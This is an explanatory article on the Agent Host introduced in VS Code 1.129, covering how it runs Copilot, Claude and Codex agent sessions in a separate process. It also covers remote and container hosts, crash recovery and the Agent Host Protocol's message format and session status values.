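# The VS Code Agent Host: how version 1.129 moved Copilot, Claude and Codex sessions into their own process

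## What VS Code 1.129 changed, and why

The Agent Host is the part of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, that runs AI coding agents in a separate process. Microsoft introduced it on 15 July 2026, in version 1.129. Until then, VS Code's built-in agent ran inside one editor window and stopped when the user closed that window. Several windows and other machines can now connect to the Agent Host's process through an open standard that Microsoft calls the Agent Host Protocol.

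In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey*, which drew more than 49,000 responses, 75.9% of respondents used VS Code. Only about 31% used agents at work, even occasionally.

### An agent fixes a failing test

A coding agent uses a language model and a set of tools to find the relevant code, change it and check the result. Suppose one automated test in a developer's JavaScript project starts to fail. The developer opens the Chat view, a panel beside the code, and types "fix the failing test".

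The model cannot do this alone, because a language model only produces text and cannot open a file or run a command. The software around it that does these things is called the *agent harness*. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) describes how one works. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the developer's message, an outline of the project and any earlier conversation. It also gives the model a list of tools, each with a description and a fixed format for requests.

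The model might reply with a short piece of structured text that requests the terminal tool with the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The harness checks the request against the user's approval rules, runs the command and includes the output in the next prompt. If the output contains an error message, the model might request the file that contains the fault, then an edit to that file, then another test run. When a reply contains no tool request, the harness can treat it as the final answer.

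Everything from the developer's message to that answer is one *turn*. Kasper calls each pass through the cycle a round, and a turn can take many rounds. Between rounds, the harness checks whether the user has cancelled. It also limits the number of tool calls and summarizes older rounds when the history grows too long for the model. The harness has to keep running for the whole turn, because if it stops partway through, the turn stops too.

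VS Code's *Understand sessions and chats* uses *session* to mean the work on one task: the project folder, the code changes and one or more chats. The developer could open a second chat in the same session and have an agent write extra tests. By default, that chat would work on the same files but start without the first chat's conversation. A *client* is a program that displays a session and passes on the developer's messages. The Chat view is a client, and a browser page can be one too.

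People often confuse the harness with the model, partly because the names overlap. Copilot, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, is a harness that offers models from several companies. Claude is the name of both Anthropic's models and a harness that VS Code runs with Anthropic's software. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. VS Code's *Understand agent harnesses* explains that a developer who picks a Claude model inside the Copilot harness is still using the Copilot harness.

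### One runtime for each window

Before the Agent Host, VS Code ran its own harness in the *extension host*. Each editor window has an extension host process that runs extensions, which are add-on programs that add features to the editor. According to VS Code's *Extension Host*, this process prevents extensions from slowing down startup or the user interface. If an extension gets stuck in a long calculation, the developer can still type.

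The agent had no such protection, because it ran in the extension host alongside the extensions. On a desktop machine, the extension host is a Node.js program, and Node.js runs ordinary JavaScript one piece at a time on a single main thread. If another extension starts a heavy indexing job just as `npm test` finishes, the harness may have to wait before it can send the test output to the model. VS Code's *Agent Host architecture* lists freedom from this kind of blocking among the benefits of the new design, but gives no figures on how often the problem occurred.

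Each window also loaded its own copy of the agent infrastructure, as the VS Code engineers Lourens, Peet and Murtaugh (2026) explain in *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions*. A developer with four projects open in four windows could therefore have four runtimes, none of which could take over a session from another.

The most visible limit was that closing the window stopped the agent's work. If the developer in the example closed it after the agent's edit but before the second test run, the turn ended before the agent had tested its change. The developer also could not continue the session from a different interface, because it belonged to that one window.

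Under the old design, a developer lost the running work when the window closed, which was a serious problem for long tasks. The saved conversation could evidently survive, because the VS Code architecture page describes users continuing sessions they created under that design. Some coverage made the loss sound greater. A DevOps.com article, *VS Code 1.129 moves agent sessions out of the editor window*, reported that a session's context disappeared along with its window, and Mitch Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told the site much the same.

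In the old design, an agent inside the extension host had the advantage of close access to the window's other extensions and could use the tools they offered. Moving the agent out made that access less direct, so the new design has to provide another way to connect the agent to those extensions.

### What the July release notes announced

Microsoft presented the Agent Host as a rebuild of how agent sessions work. According to the release notes, *Visual Studio Code 1.129* (2026), a dedicated process now runs harnesses such as Copilot, Claude and Codex, and several windows can connect to the same session and show it at the same time. The developer could start the test fix in an editor window, next to the code, and follow it live in the Agents window, a separate VS Code window for starting, watching and reviewing agent work across projects.

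The notes focus on this benefit and do not cover what happens when someone closes a window in the middle of a turn. According to the architecture page, the turn can continue as long as the Agent Host keeps running. For a session on the developer's own machine, this means leaving the VS Code application open.

The extension host still runs extensions. An extension can still offer a tool to an agent on the Agent Host, but the tool works only while the window that provides it stays connected.

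The Agent Host was optional in July, when Microsoft was still developing it and had only begun to roll it out. To try it, a user had to turn on the setting `chat.agentHost.enabled` and then choose one of the new harnesses from a menu. Claude also required a separate setting. Developers at a company might not have been able to make this choice themselves, because an organization's administrator controls the main setting, according to Help Net Security's *VS Code agent host runs Copilot, Claude, and Codex*. Microsoft has since enabled the Agent Host in the standard version of the editor, and it plans to remove the older harness, which it calls Local, in February 2027.

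The release also added an experimental panel to the Agents window for reviewing files and changes beside the conversation, a `!` prefix that runs a chat message as a terminal command, and a preview of a redesigned interface. On the Agent Host, agents gained tools for creating and messaging other sessions, and developers who get Copilot through a GitHub Enterprise server could now sign in.

The panel, the prefix and the interface preview were easier to advertise than a new process. GitHub's (2026) summary of the five VS Code releases from July includes all three but never mentions the Agent Host by name.

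### Why Microsoft moved the agents

Six weeks later, on 26 August, Lourens and colleagues at Microsoft explained that the change combined two projects. One was to let sessions outlast the folder or window in which they began, and the other was to rebuild Copilot in VS Code on GitHub's Copilot software development kit (SDK).

The first project had been under way since late 2025, when VS Code users already had several agents to keep track of. In November the team introduced Agent Sessions, a single list of sessions that VS Code's *A Unified Experience for all Coding Agents* (2025) presented as a way to see which agents were running and where. Version 1.107, released in December, let a local agent keep working after the user closed its chat, as Neowin's *Visual Studio Code 1.107 launches with multi-agent orchestration and Agent HQ* reported. In the test example, the developer could now start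 the fix, close the conversation and begin a second task while the first ran.

Users can also close the folder, the window or the whole application. The December change dealt only with closing the chat. It left the harness in the window's extension host, so closing the window still ended the turn. Lourens and colleagues write that the next step was to keep sessions going after their folder closed and to let them move between the editor and VS Code's other interfaces. Improving the chat panel could not achieve this, because the session had to run outside the window.

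Developers did have other ways to leave an agent alone with a task. VS Code's *Your Home for Multi-Agent Development* (2026) described the options in February, when version 1.109 let Claude and Codex run alongside Copilot. A local agent worked interactively and directly in the developer's folder. A background agent worked unattended through a command-line program, in a separate copy of the files, and a cloud agent ran on remote machines. Developers therefore had to judge in advance how closely a task would need watching, which is hard with a failing test because the cause may be a typo or a problem that takes all afternoon to fix.

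The second project was about Copilot's behavior. GitHub offers Copilot in VS Code, as a command-line program called Copilot CLI, and as a standalone app. VS Code had its own built-in harness, so Copilot could handle the same request with different instructions and tools depending on where the developer typed it. For example, according to the 1.129 release notes, prompt files, in which users define their own chat commands, worked only in VS Code's Local harness, while other harnesses used a different format, skills. The release included an experimental tool to convert prompt files into skills.

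The Copilot SDK gives other programs the same agent runtime that Copilot uses, including its planning, tool calls and file edits. It left preview in June 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot SDK is now generally available* (2026), about six weeks before VS Code 1.129. By building on it, the VS Code team could make the editor's Copilot consistent with the other products.

Lourens and colleagues give consistency as the reason. Saving work may well have been another, though this is a guess, since the engineers do not say so themselves. Kasper's article from May shows how much work a harness takes. Claude and GPT models use different tools to edit files, different versions of Claude get different instructions, and the team checks and retunes these tools and instructions before it ships a new model. A company with two harnesses for the same assistant would presumably do much of this work twice.

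VS Code's *Choose an agent harness* warns that a shared runtime does not guarantee the same tools, models or permissions in every Copilot product, and that sessions on the Copilot harness cannot use every tool that VS Code or its extensions provide. Copilot becomes more predictable for people who move between the editor and the command line, but parts of a routine built around the Local harness may no longer work.

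It is less obvious that the two projects needed the same solution. Sessions had to run outside the window to outlast it, but the SDK is a Node.js library that an extension could probably have loaded inside the old extension host. Lourens and colleagues claim only that doing both at once gave them an opportunity to reconsider how VS Code runs harnesses in general. That seems fair. If the team was going to replace Copilot's harness anyway, it made sense to put the new one in a separate process from the start.

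Other companies' agents gave Microsoft another reason to move sessions out of VS Code's windows. Claude had come to VS Code with Anthropic's own harness, and Microsoft wanted users to have a consistent kind of session while Copilot and Claude kept their separate tools and ways of working. A shared process outside the windows could run both agents.

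## Where the Agent Host runs and what keeps a session alive

The Agent Host can run on the developer's own computer, in a container or on a remote server. An agent keeps working only while the host process and the machine it runs on keep running, so a developer needs to know where the host is before closing a window or a laptop lid.

### The client, the Agent Host and the extension host

In the earlier example of the failing test, the Chat view is only a client, and the Agent Host runs the harness. According to VS Code's architecture page, the host can manage sessions and work with the project folder on its own. It can therefore read the code, edit it and run `npm test` with no window connected.

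An extension in the extension host doesn't need to run the harness to define a custom agent, offer a tool or supply an MCP server (a program that provides tools through the Model Context Protocol standard). A busy extension may still slow down the tools that extensions provide, but it no longer delays the harness.

On a desktop machine, the Agent Host is a *utility process*, a background process that belongs to the VS Code application. Each editor window exchanges messages with it through a message port, a direct channel between two processes of the same application. All editor windows and the Agents window connect to this one process, so four open projects no longer need four runtimes.

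One drawback of sharing a process is that a crash of the Agent Host can interrupt every session on the machine. Under the old design, a crash in one window's extension host stopped only that window's agent.

A message port cannot reach another computer, so on a remote machine the Agent Host runs as a standalone server. VS Code connects to it over WebSocket, a common standard for keeping a two-way network connection open. The messages follow the Agent Host Protocol. Lourens and colleagues explain that a long-lived host may have to work with several versions of VS Code, so the two sides needed a standard way to communicate. For example, a server might still be running last month's host when the developer updates VS Code on a laptop.

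### Starting the host and recovering from a crash

On the desktop, a process manager starts the host only when something needs it, according to Microsoft's *Architecture*, a design guide for the protocol's server. The manager also restarts the host if it exits unexpectedly, up to five times according to the guide as it stood in May 2026. Without some limit, a fault that crashed the host at startup could make VS Code restart it forever.

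The restart limit may no longer be five. On 13 August, Rob Lourens, one of the engineers who announced the Agent Host, changed the restart limits along with other parts of the startup and shutdown code. Navigara, a service that measures programmers' output, reproduces the commit message describing the change in *roblourens* (2026). The message mentions the limits without a figure.

Restarting the process does not finish the work it was doing. If the host crashes while `npm test` is running, the unfinished turn should count as failed under the protocol rules in Microsoft's *Connection Lifecycle*. Any edit the agent had already saved is still on the disk. The rules also make restarting optional, so a company that builds its own host could leave the restart to the user. Once a host is running again, clients reconnect to it.

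On 26 August, Lourens added a Try Again button for some failed turns in the Copilot harness. It continues the same turn without a new message from the user. According to the commit message reproduced by Navigara, this also works after a restart. One of the accompanying tests covers an error just after a tool call finishes. In the example, if the test run ended normally but the next request to the model failed, the developer could select Try Again and the agent would continue from the test output without rerunning the command.

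The button is for recoverable errors, and a crash halfway through a command may be harder to recover from. Rerunning a test suite is usually safe, but rerunning a command that was changing a database might not be, because it may already have made changes before the crash.

### Connecting to another machine

Microsoft previewed remote hosts eight weeks before the July release. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.121* (2026), the release notes for 20 May, described a lightweight process that runs on a remote machine and keeps its sessions going when the client disconnects. The developer controls the sessions from the Agents window, but the sessions and the project stay on the remote machine.

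One way to connect is SSH, the usual method for logging in to a server over an encrypted connection. The developer picks a server from an existing list or types an address such as `user@hostname`. VS Code then installs its command-line program on the server, if necessary, and starts the Agent Host. SSH suits a development server the developer can already log in to.

These SSH connections had a serious security flaw until August. A server proves its identity with a cryptographic key, but these connections accepted any key from any server, according to a commit message from Lourens dated 7 August. An impostor could have posed as the developer's server and collected a password. VS Code now checks the key before it sends any credentials and refuses to connect if a known server's key has changed unexpectedly.

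On Windows, the Agents window can also connect to a host in the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux inside Windows. The agent then edits files and runs commands on the Linux side, so `npm test` uses the Linux installation of Node.js. Both systems run on the same computer, so putting it to sleep affects them both.

SSH is less convenient for a desktop computer behind a home router, because other machines often cannot connect to it directly. A *dev tunnel* solves this by passing the connection through an online service. After running `code tunnel` on the desktop and signing in with a GitHub or Microsoft account, the developer can select the tunnel from another machine. Microsoft's *Run and manage remote agent sessions* warns against tunnels that allow anonymous access. Anyone who found the address could start an agent session, and if the host approved tool calls automatically,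 that session could run commands with the developer's credentials.

Tunnels also let the developer use a browser as the client. The developer can check on the test fix, send a follow-up message or start another task from a device that does not have VS Code. The browser can connect through a dev tunnel or a GitHub environment, but not directly over SSH. The agent stays on the host machine.

A *GitHub environment*, a feature still in preview, is a machine that the developer already owns and has registered with a GitHub account. Its sessions can then appear in VS Code, the GitHub Copilot app, Copilot CLI, GitHub.com and GitHub Mobile, although these clients do not all support the same sessions and actions. GitHub does not copy the project's files to another computer, but it does keep a copy of the session's actions so that it can list sessions and show their history. Microsoft notes that the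 conversation is not end-to-end encrypted, so a team with confidential code may prefer SSH.

Since version 1.147, developers can also share an SSH server, WSL system or tunnel as a GitHub environment. When a developer disconnects from a shared machine, VS Code offers a Keep Sharing option. This closes the direct connection but leaves the remote Agent Host running, so the developer can return to the same sessions through GitHub.

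The developer's laptop can be the host in any of these arrangements. The Remote Connections menu, in the Chat view and the Agents window, makes the laptop's sessions available to other devices through a tunnel or GitHub. The developer could start the test fix at a desk and follow it on a phone at lunch, but the laptop has to stay awake and online with VS Code open. Sessions on the older Local harness can't be shared this way.

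These connections are separate from VS Code's older Remote Development feature, which opens a project on another machine in the editor. There, the developer can edit and debug the code and start a chat that uses the remote machine's tools. Reopening the project may not bring back an earlier agent session, so to continue the test fix, the developer needs to select its session from the list.

### Starting a host from the command line

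A developer can start a standalone host by typing `code agent host` in a terminal. By default, the host listens on *localhost*, the address a computer uses for itself, so programs on other machines cannot connect to it. It also requires a connection token, a secret string that works like a password. The token helps keep out other programs on the same computer, which can still try to connect. On a shared server, some of those programs may belong to other people.

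The `--tunnel` option lets the developer connect to the host from another machine through a dev tunnel. Lourens and colleagues recommend the basic command to programmers who want to write their own client, because it gives them a host to test against.

Starting a host this way may also help a developer who wants to quit the editor during a long task. VS Code must stay open for sessions that the desktop application manages, but a host started from a terminal should keep running after the editor quits, unless someone stops the command or shuts down the machine.

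### Dev Containers and Cloud sessions

Many projects describe their development environment in a configuration file so that everyone on the team gets the same tools. VS Code can use this file to build a *Dev Container*, an isolated environment with its own software, run by Docker. When a session uses a Dev Container, the Agent Host runs inside the container and the Agents window stays outside. If the container has Node.js 20 and the laptop has version 22, the agent's `npm test` uses version 20.

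Version 1.138, released on 16 September 2026, introduced this option for folders on the developer's own machine, according to Microsoft's release notes, *Visual Studio Code 1.138*. Version 1.139 extended it to machines reached over SSH, a tunnel or WSL, although the browser version of the Agents window cannot start such a session. In late November, version 1.148 added an experimental ready-made Ubuntu container for projects without a configuration file, as the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *微软发布 Visual Studio Code 1.148*.

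Teams rebuild their containers when a project's tools change, and a rebuild used to delete the Copilot chat sessions stored inside. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.147* describes an experimental fix that stores the sessions on a Docker volume, which survives the rebuild. Only containers that VS Code creates after the developer turns on the necessary settings can use the volume. An existing container must therefore be rebuilt once more, and its older sessions may not survive that rebuild.

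*Cloud* is a separate, experimental option that runs Copilot on computers managed by the provider. It suits developers who do not want to keep a machine switched on. Starting a Cloud session creates a new session and does not move an existing one from the developer's own host. The provider controls how long the cloud environment lasts, so a developer might return to find the conversation still there but the environment gone.

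### The files and the model can be in different places

The location of the Agent Host determines where the agent edits files and runs commands, but not where the language model runs. The model is usually on a provider's servers, and the harness sends it prompts over the internet.

A local session can therefore still send code to another company. When the agent in the example opens the faulty file on the laptop, the harness may include the file's contents in the next prompt. Moving the host into a container or onto the team's own server does not change this. A developer who needs to keep the code away from outside companies also has to consider which model to use.

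Because of this separation, a powerful remote server may run the project's tests much faster than the laptop, but it will not speed up the model's replies.

With several machines connected, a developer can easily start a task on the wrong one. Microsoft suggests asking the agent for the operating system and current folder before letting it edit anything. If the developer meant to use a Linux server and the agent reports macOS, the session is probably running on the laptop.

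### What happens to one task under five interruptions

Suppose the agent has edited the faulty file and is rerunning the tests, which take twenty minutes. The table compares a host on the developer's laptop with a host on a remote server. In both cases, the model runs on a provider's servers and the agent uses only the host's own tools.

| Event | Agent Host on the laptop | Agent Host on a remote server |
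|---|---|---|
| The developer closes the folder | The turn continues if VS Code stays open | The turn continues |
| VS Code quits on the laptop | The host stops and the turn ends | The turn continues |
| The laptop sleeps | Work stops, and the turn may fail after the laptop wakes | The turn continues |
| The laptop loses its network connection | The tests can finish, but the agent cannot reach the model | The turn continues, and the client can reconnect later |
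| The remote server shuts down | No effect | The host stops and the turn ends |

Closing the folder is the case Microsoft most clearly designed for. Lourens and colleagues suggest starting a task, closing the folder while the agent is working and reopening it later to see that the session has continued. On Windows and Linux, though, closing the last open window normally quits VS Code. A developer with only one window can keep VS Code running by using the command for closing the folder, which leaves an empty window open.

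Quitting VS Code stops the local host. Code that Lourens added on 13 August gives the host a limited time to save its data and finish sending messages before it exits. That helps preserve the session, but it cannot keep a twenty-minute test run going. When the developer reopens VS Code, the conversation should be there, with the task unfinished. If the host is on a server, quitting VS Code on the laptop disconnects a client but does not stop the host.

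The effect of putting the laptop to sleep is harder to predict. Sleep suspends both the host and the test command, and both would normally resume when the laptop wakes. By then, a connection to the model may have timed out. The turn might carry on, or the developer might have to restart it.

A developer can start a long task on a laptop, close it and pick up the same session from another machine if the host is on a remote machine. If the host is on the laptop, closing the lid normally suspends the agent too, and no other device can connect to the session until the laptop wakes. Some press coverage of the July release left out this distinction. The misunderstanding may have come from the May release notes, where Microsoft told users they could close their laptops while an agent continued, but was describing remote hosts.

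Version 1.148 made local sessions somewhat more dependable with a preview feature that, according to IT之家, can stop a supported host from automatically going to sleep while an agent is working. Developers can set it to work always, only when a laptop is plugged in, or never. The feature prevents sleep caused by inactivity. Closing the lid is a separate trigger on most laptops, so it would be unwise to count on the feature then.

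A sleeping laptop also delays scheduled work. Version 1.147, which Microsoft's *VS Code Blog* dates to 18 November 2026, adds an experimental option to send a request to a local agent at a chosen time. If the developer schedules another test run for 7 a.m. and the laptop is asleep then, VS Code does not wake it. The host processes the request when it is next available.

A network failure can break the connection between the developer and the agent, or the one between the agent and the model. With a local host, the Chat view and the agent are on the same machine and can still communicate. The tests can finish unless they need the internet, but the harness cannot send the results to an online model. With a remote host, if the laptop loses its connection, only the developer is cut off. The server can still reach the model, and when the laptop reconnects, it receives the changes it missed. Until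 then, the Agents window may show a saved copy of the conversation that cannot accept new messages.

The agent may still need the developer before it finishes the task. If it asks for permission to run a command while no client is connected, it presumably has to wait until someone reconnects and answers, so an unattended agent could spend most of the night waiting.

If the remote server shuts down, the agent stops, but the files remain on the server's disk. Connecting from the laptop will not turn the server back on. Once it is running again, VS Code can start a new host process over SSH. With a dev tunnel, someone may first have to restart the tunnel on the server. A Cloud session avoids all five interruptions in the table because it does not depend on the laptop or the server.

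To stop an agent, developers need to cancel the task in its session. Disconnecting the client or turning off remote access does not cancel the task, so an agent making the wrong changes on a server will keep making them after the developer closes the laptop.

### Why some tools disappear with a window

The Agent Host can edit files and run terminal commands by itself, but some tools belong to a client, such as those that control VS Code's built-in browser and those from installed extensions. When a client connects, it sends descriptions of its tools to the host, which adds them to the session. The model can then call them like any other tool. The host forwards each call to the client, which runs the tool and returns the result.

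Suppose the developer has installed an extension that looks up a test's past failures in a company database. The Agent Host has a description of the tool, but the lookup code runs in the editor window's extension host. Closing the window stops that extension host, so the agent can no longer use the tool, even though its session is still running.

In the example, the agent could still finish because it needs only the files and `npm test`. An agent that needed the database would have to get the information another way or stop and ask for help. If a long, unattended task will need anything from an extension, the window has to stay open, and if the host is on a remote server, the laptop also has to stay awake and connected.

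Moving to a different client can have a similar effect. According to VS Code's architecture page, extension tools are available only in chats in an editor window where the extension is running, so a developer who continues the session from a phone should not expect the lookup tool to work.

Browser tools can cause confusion when the client and the host are on different machines. An agent might start a web app at `localhost:3000` on a remote server, but on the developer's laptop that address would normally refer to the laptop. The `workbench.browser.enableRemoteProxy` setting lets VS Code's built-in browser open the remote app at its original address. The developer can then share the page with the agent.

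An experimental feature lets an agent in the Agents window start a session on another connected computer, perhaps to run the same tests on Windows. That computer needs its own copy of the project, because the agent's tools do not transfer one. Microsoft tells developers to keep the original Agents window open and connected so that the two sessions can exchange messages. If the window closes, the tests can still finish, but the first agent may not receive the results. Even with the window open, the second agent does not send its final answer automatically, so the developer has to ask for it in the original request.

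## How the Agent Host Protocol represents a session

The Agent Host Protocol (AHP) treats a session as shared data. The host keeps the authoritative copy, each client keeps a copy of the parts it displays, and most messages between them describe changes to that data. A developer who opens the test fix on a laptop and then on a phone should therefore see the same conversation, running command and edited files on both.

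VS Code adopted version 1.0.0 of AHP on 21 August 2026. Connor Peet, another engineer who announced the Agent Host, listed the main changes in a commit message that appears in Navigara's *Connor Peet* (2026). The messages below follow version 0.4.0, from June, updated with the changes Peet listed where they affect the example. According to the Agent Host Protocol's *Changelog*, version 0.4.0 gave each chat its own channel. Examples with `copilot:/` addresses or actions such as `session/turnStarted` come from earlier drafts.

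### Requests, notifications and channels

AHP messages follow JSON-RPC, a standard that lets one program call functions in another by exchanging structured text. Microsoft's *Specification Overview* explains the two ways to send a message. A *request* has an ID, and the receiver must send back exactly one response with the same ID. A *notification* has no ID and gets no response.

The client creates a session with a request, so that the response can report any failure. Streamed text arrives in notifications, which require no response. A long reply may come in hundreds of fragments, and acknowledging each one would only add traffic.

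A client rarely needs all the data on the host, so AHP divides the data into *channels*, each with its own address. A phone that shows only a list of sessions, for example, does not have to receive every line that `npm test` prints. The root channel, `ahp-root://`, describes the host itself, including its agents and their models. A session has an address such as `ahp-session:/s1`, and a chat has one such as `ahp-chat:/c1`, though real addresses normally contain a long random identifier. Terminals and sets of file changes also have channels.

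A client *subscribes* to a channel to follow it. The host replies with a *snapshot*, a full copy of the channel's current state, and then sends each later change as an *action*. A few channels, such as those for diagnostic data, have no state and therefore no snapshot.

### How actions change the shared state

An action is a typed message that describes one change. For example, `chat/delta` adds text to a reply. The client applies it with a *reducer*, a function that takes the current state and an action and returns the new state. If the reply so far is "The test fails" and the action contains " because of a typo", the reducer returns a state in which the reply is "The test fails because of a typo". The reducer does not read files, use the network or have any other side effect.

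Microsoft's *What is the Agent Host Protocol?* explains that the host and its clients run the same reducer code. Two clients that start from the same snapshot and apply the same actions in the same order therefore end up with the same state. Web developers may recognize this approach from Redux, a JavaScript library. Clients in other languages need equivalent reducers, and the Agent Host Protocol's *Crate ahp* documents a Rust version ported from the TypeScript original.

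A reducer that used any outside information could break this agreement. Before version 1.0.0, the chat reducer took a chat's last-modified time from the local clock, so two computers could apply the same action and record different times. It now calculates the time from data in the turn, according to the commit message that Navigara reproduces.

AHP uses *commands*, which are JSON-RPC requests, for client operations that don't fit into a single action. For example, `createSession` makes the host start a harness, and `fetchTurns` loads old messages.

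AHP also uses *notification* for short announcements that are not part of the shared state. For instance, the host sends `root/sessionAdded` so that clients can add a new session to their lists. The term is broader in JSON-RPC, where it means any message without a response. Actions also travel as JSON-RPC notifications, each inside a `dispatchAction` message from a client or an `action` message from the host.

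A client that misses an action can catch up from a later snapshot, which includes the effects of every earlier action. Snapshots don't include missed announcements, so a client that misses one has to request the list of sessions again with `listSessions`, a command in Microsoft's *Root Channel*.

### Why the host sends text that is ready to display

Copilot, Claude and Codex each produce their own stream of events, which adapters inside the host translate into AHP's common form. If the host forwarded the events unchanged, every client would need code for every harness, and a change to one harness could break every client.

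For a tool call, that form includes a sentence to show while the tool runs and another for afterward, perhaps "Running npm test" and "Ran npm test". VS Code's interface shows terminal commands as code blocks with their output and uses these sentences for all other tools. According to Microsoft, the interface never checks a tool's name. The name is in the data mainly for debugging.

A client can therefore display tools that are newer than the client itself. A small browser client also needs much less code than it would if it had to handle three harnesses.

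The host controls the wording of text such as the labels on approval buttons. A client can state its preferred language when it connects, and the host should then translate this text. A client cannot build a richer display for a particular tool if the common fields lack the necessary details. Hosts can put extra information in the optional `_meta` field, but a client that relies on it becomes tied to one host or harness again.

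### One task, message by message

Suppose the developer connects a laptop to a host on a remote server and asks Copilot to fix the failing test. The editor window begins with `initialize`:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "initialize",
  "params": {
    "channel": "ahp-root://",
    "protocolVersions": ["0.4.0"],
    "clientId": "laptop-window",
    "initialSubscriptions": ["ahp-root://"]
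  }
}
```

The host chooses one of the offered versions, or returns an error if it supports none of them. It returns the chosen version with a snapshot of the root channel, so the window can now list the available agents and models. With the `initialSubscriptions` field, the window doesn't need to send a separate `subscribe` request. If the agent requires the developer to sign in, the window should also obtain an access token and pass it to the host.

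To create the session, the window chooses the address `ahp-session:/s1` and sends it in a `createSession` request, along with the project folder and the choice of Copilot. It then subscribes to that address. Starting a harness can take a while, so the first snapshot gives the session's state as `creating`, and the window can show the new session in the meantime. Under Microsoft's *Session Channel* specification, the host sends `session/ready` once the harness has started, or `session/creationFailed` if it could not start.

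The conversation needs a chat, which the window requests with `createChat`. In Microsoft's *Chat Channel* reference, the client chooses the chat's address, but in its specification, also titled *Chat Channel*, the host does. In both versions, the host adds the chat to the session's list and the window subscribes to the chat.

The developer presses Enter, and the window starts a turn:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
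  "method": "dispatchAction",
  "params": {
    "channel": "ahp-chat:/c1",
    "clientSeq": 1,
    "action": {
      "type": "chat/turnStarted",
      "turnId": "t1",
      "message": {
        "text": "fix the failing test",
        "origin": { "kind": "user" }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

This message has no `id`, so the window does not wait for a response and can show the developer's text immediately. The host checks the action and sends it back to the window, adding a reason if it rejects the action. In version 1.0.0, turns also include a start time and a duration, which the reducer uses to date the chat.

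When the model begins to reply, the host first sends `chat/responsePart` to create an empty block of text. It then fills the block with a series of `chat/delta` actions:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "action",
  "params": {
    "channel": "ahp-chat:/c1",
    "serverSeq": 48,
    "origin": null,
    "action": {
      "type": "chat/delta",
      "turnId": "t1",
      "partId": "p1",
      "content": "I'll run the tests first."
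    }
  }
}
```

The `serverSeq` number gives the action's place in the host's order of events, and `origin` is empty because no client sent this action.

Next, the model requests the terminal tool. The host sends `chat/toolCallStart` while the request is still arriving from the model, and `chat/toolCallReady` when it is complete. If the user's settings already allow `npm test`, the tool call moves straight to `running`. Otherwise it moves to `pending-confirmation`, and the window shows the developer a confirmation prompt. Besides yes and no, the host can offer choices such as approving the tool for the whole session. It can also let the developer edit the command first, perhaps to run a single test file.

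When the developer approves, the window sends `chat/toolCallConfirmed` and the tool call becomes `running`. Its state can include the address of a terminal channel, so a client can subscribe to that channel and show the test output live. If the developer refuses, the tool call becomes `cancelled`, and the developer can suggest what the agent should do instead.

A tool call can need approval again while it is running, for example if a step requires another permission. The host can also prompt the developer to approve a result before the tool call finishes. When the tests finish and the result doesn't need approval, `chat/toolCallComplete` records it and the model continues.

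After the edit and the second test run, the host sends `chat/turnComplete`. If the developer has left a *queued* message, which waits for the current turn to end, the host should now start a new turn with it. A *steering* message goes into the running turn, at a moment the host chooses. "Don't change the test itself" would be more useful as a steering message, because the agent may already have changed the test by the end of the turn.

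### How a number represents a session's status

A list of sessions needs to show which ones are working and which are waiting for the developer. AHP puts this information into one number. Microsoft's *Session Channel* reference defines these values:

| Status | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 | No turn is active |
| Error | 2 | The session ended with an error |
| In progress | 8 | A turn is active |
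| Input needed | 24 (8 + 16) | A turn is waiting for an answer or an approval |
| Read | 32 | The user has viewed the session since it last changed |
| Archived | 64 | The user has archived the session |

While the model is writing, the test-fix session has status 8. When the agent asks for permission to run `npm test`, the status becomes 24. In binary, 8 is 01000 and 24 is 11000, so both contain the bit worth 8.

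A *bitwise AND*, written `&`, keeps only the bits set in both numbers. Both `8 & 8` and `24 & 8` equal 8, so checking whether `status & 8` equals 8 finds every session with an unfinished turn. Checking whether the status is exactly 8 would miss the session waiting for approval and a running session with status 40 (8 + 32), which the developer has already viewed.

To find sessions that need input, a client should check that the session's status ANDed with 24 is exactly 24, or test for the bit worth 16. If it accepted any nonzero result, it would mark every running session as waiting for the developer, because `8 & 24` equals 8.

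### One status for several chats

Each chat has its own status, but the session list shows only one per session. According to Microsoft, the host normally uses the status of the *default chat*, the one that receives messages when the user has not chosen a chat. If there is no default, it uses the status of the chat that changed most recently. If any chat needs input or has an error, that chat's status takes priority.

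Suppose the developer's default chat has finished and a second chat is writing extra tests. If the second chat asks for permission to run a command, the session's status becomes 24, even though the default chat is idle. The list can also show the activity description from the chat that needs attention.

If the second chat is just working, however, the session takes the default chat's idle status under the rules, so the list could show the session as idle while an agent is still editing files. A client can avoid this by subscribing to the session and checking its chats. If one chat has failed and another needs approval, the host could presumably set both flags, for a status of 26.

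A developer can open a new chat or *fork* an existing one, which copies the conversation up to a chosen turn so that it can continue differently. An agent's tool can also create a chat for a helper agent. A client might show the helper's chat as read-only or hide it. In version 1.0.0, users can no longer fork a whole session, and the editor's Fork Conversation command creates another chat in the same session.

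The host may give each chat its own folder, such as a Git *worktree* (a second working folder of the same repository). Two agents can then edit the same file without overwriting each other's work, and another agent can merge the results. AHP sets no limit on how many helpers can create further helpers and leaves it to the host to prevent a runaway chain.

### Loading long conversations

A client can load old turns as the developer scrolls. Suppose a chat has 100 turns and the client sends `fetchTurns` with a limit of 20. The host returns turns 81 to 100, oldest first, and indicates that earlier turns remain. The client can then request the 20 turns before turn 81. The host may return fewer turns than the client requested.

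Individual results can also be large, such as a screenshot or thousands of lines of test output. The state can contain just the address and approximate size of such content, and the client downloads the content with `resourceRead` when the developer wants to see it. According to Microsoft's *Common Types*, this is done to keep the state small.

### Changesets describe edits without assuming Git

After the test fix, the developer will want to see what the agent changed. AHP calls a set of file changes a *changeset*. A session can offer several changesets, such as all changes since it began, the changes from one turn, or the difference between two turns. The session's state lists them briefly, and a client subscribes only to the ones it will show.

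For changes from a single turn, the host supplies an address with a placeholder, such as `ahp-changeset:/s1/{turnId}`. The client replaces `{turnId}` with the turn's ID, such as `t1`, and subscribes to that address. The host may need time to work out the differences, so a changeset starts as `computing` and later becomes `ready` or reports an error.

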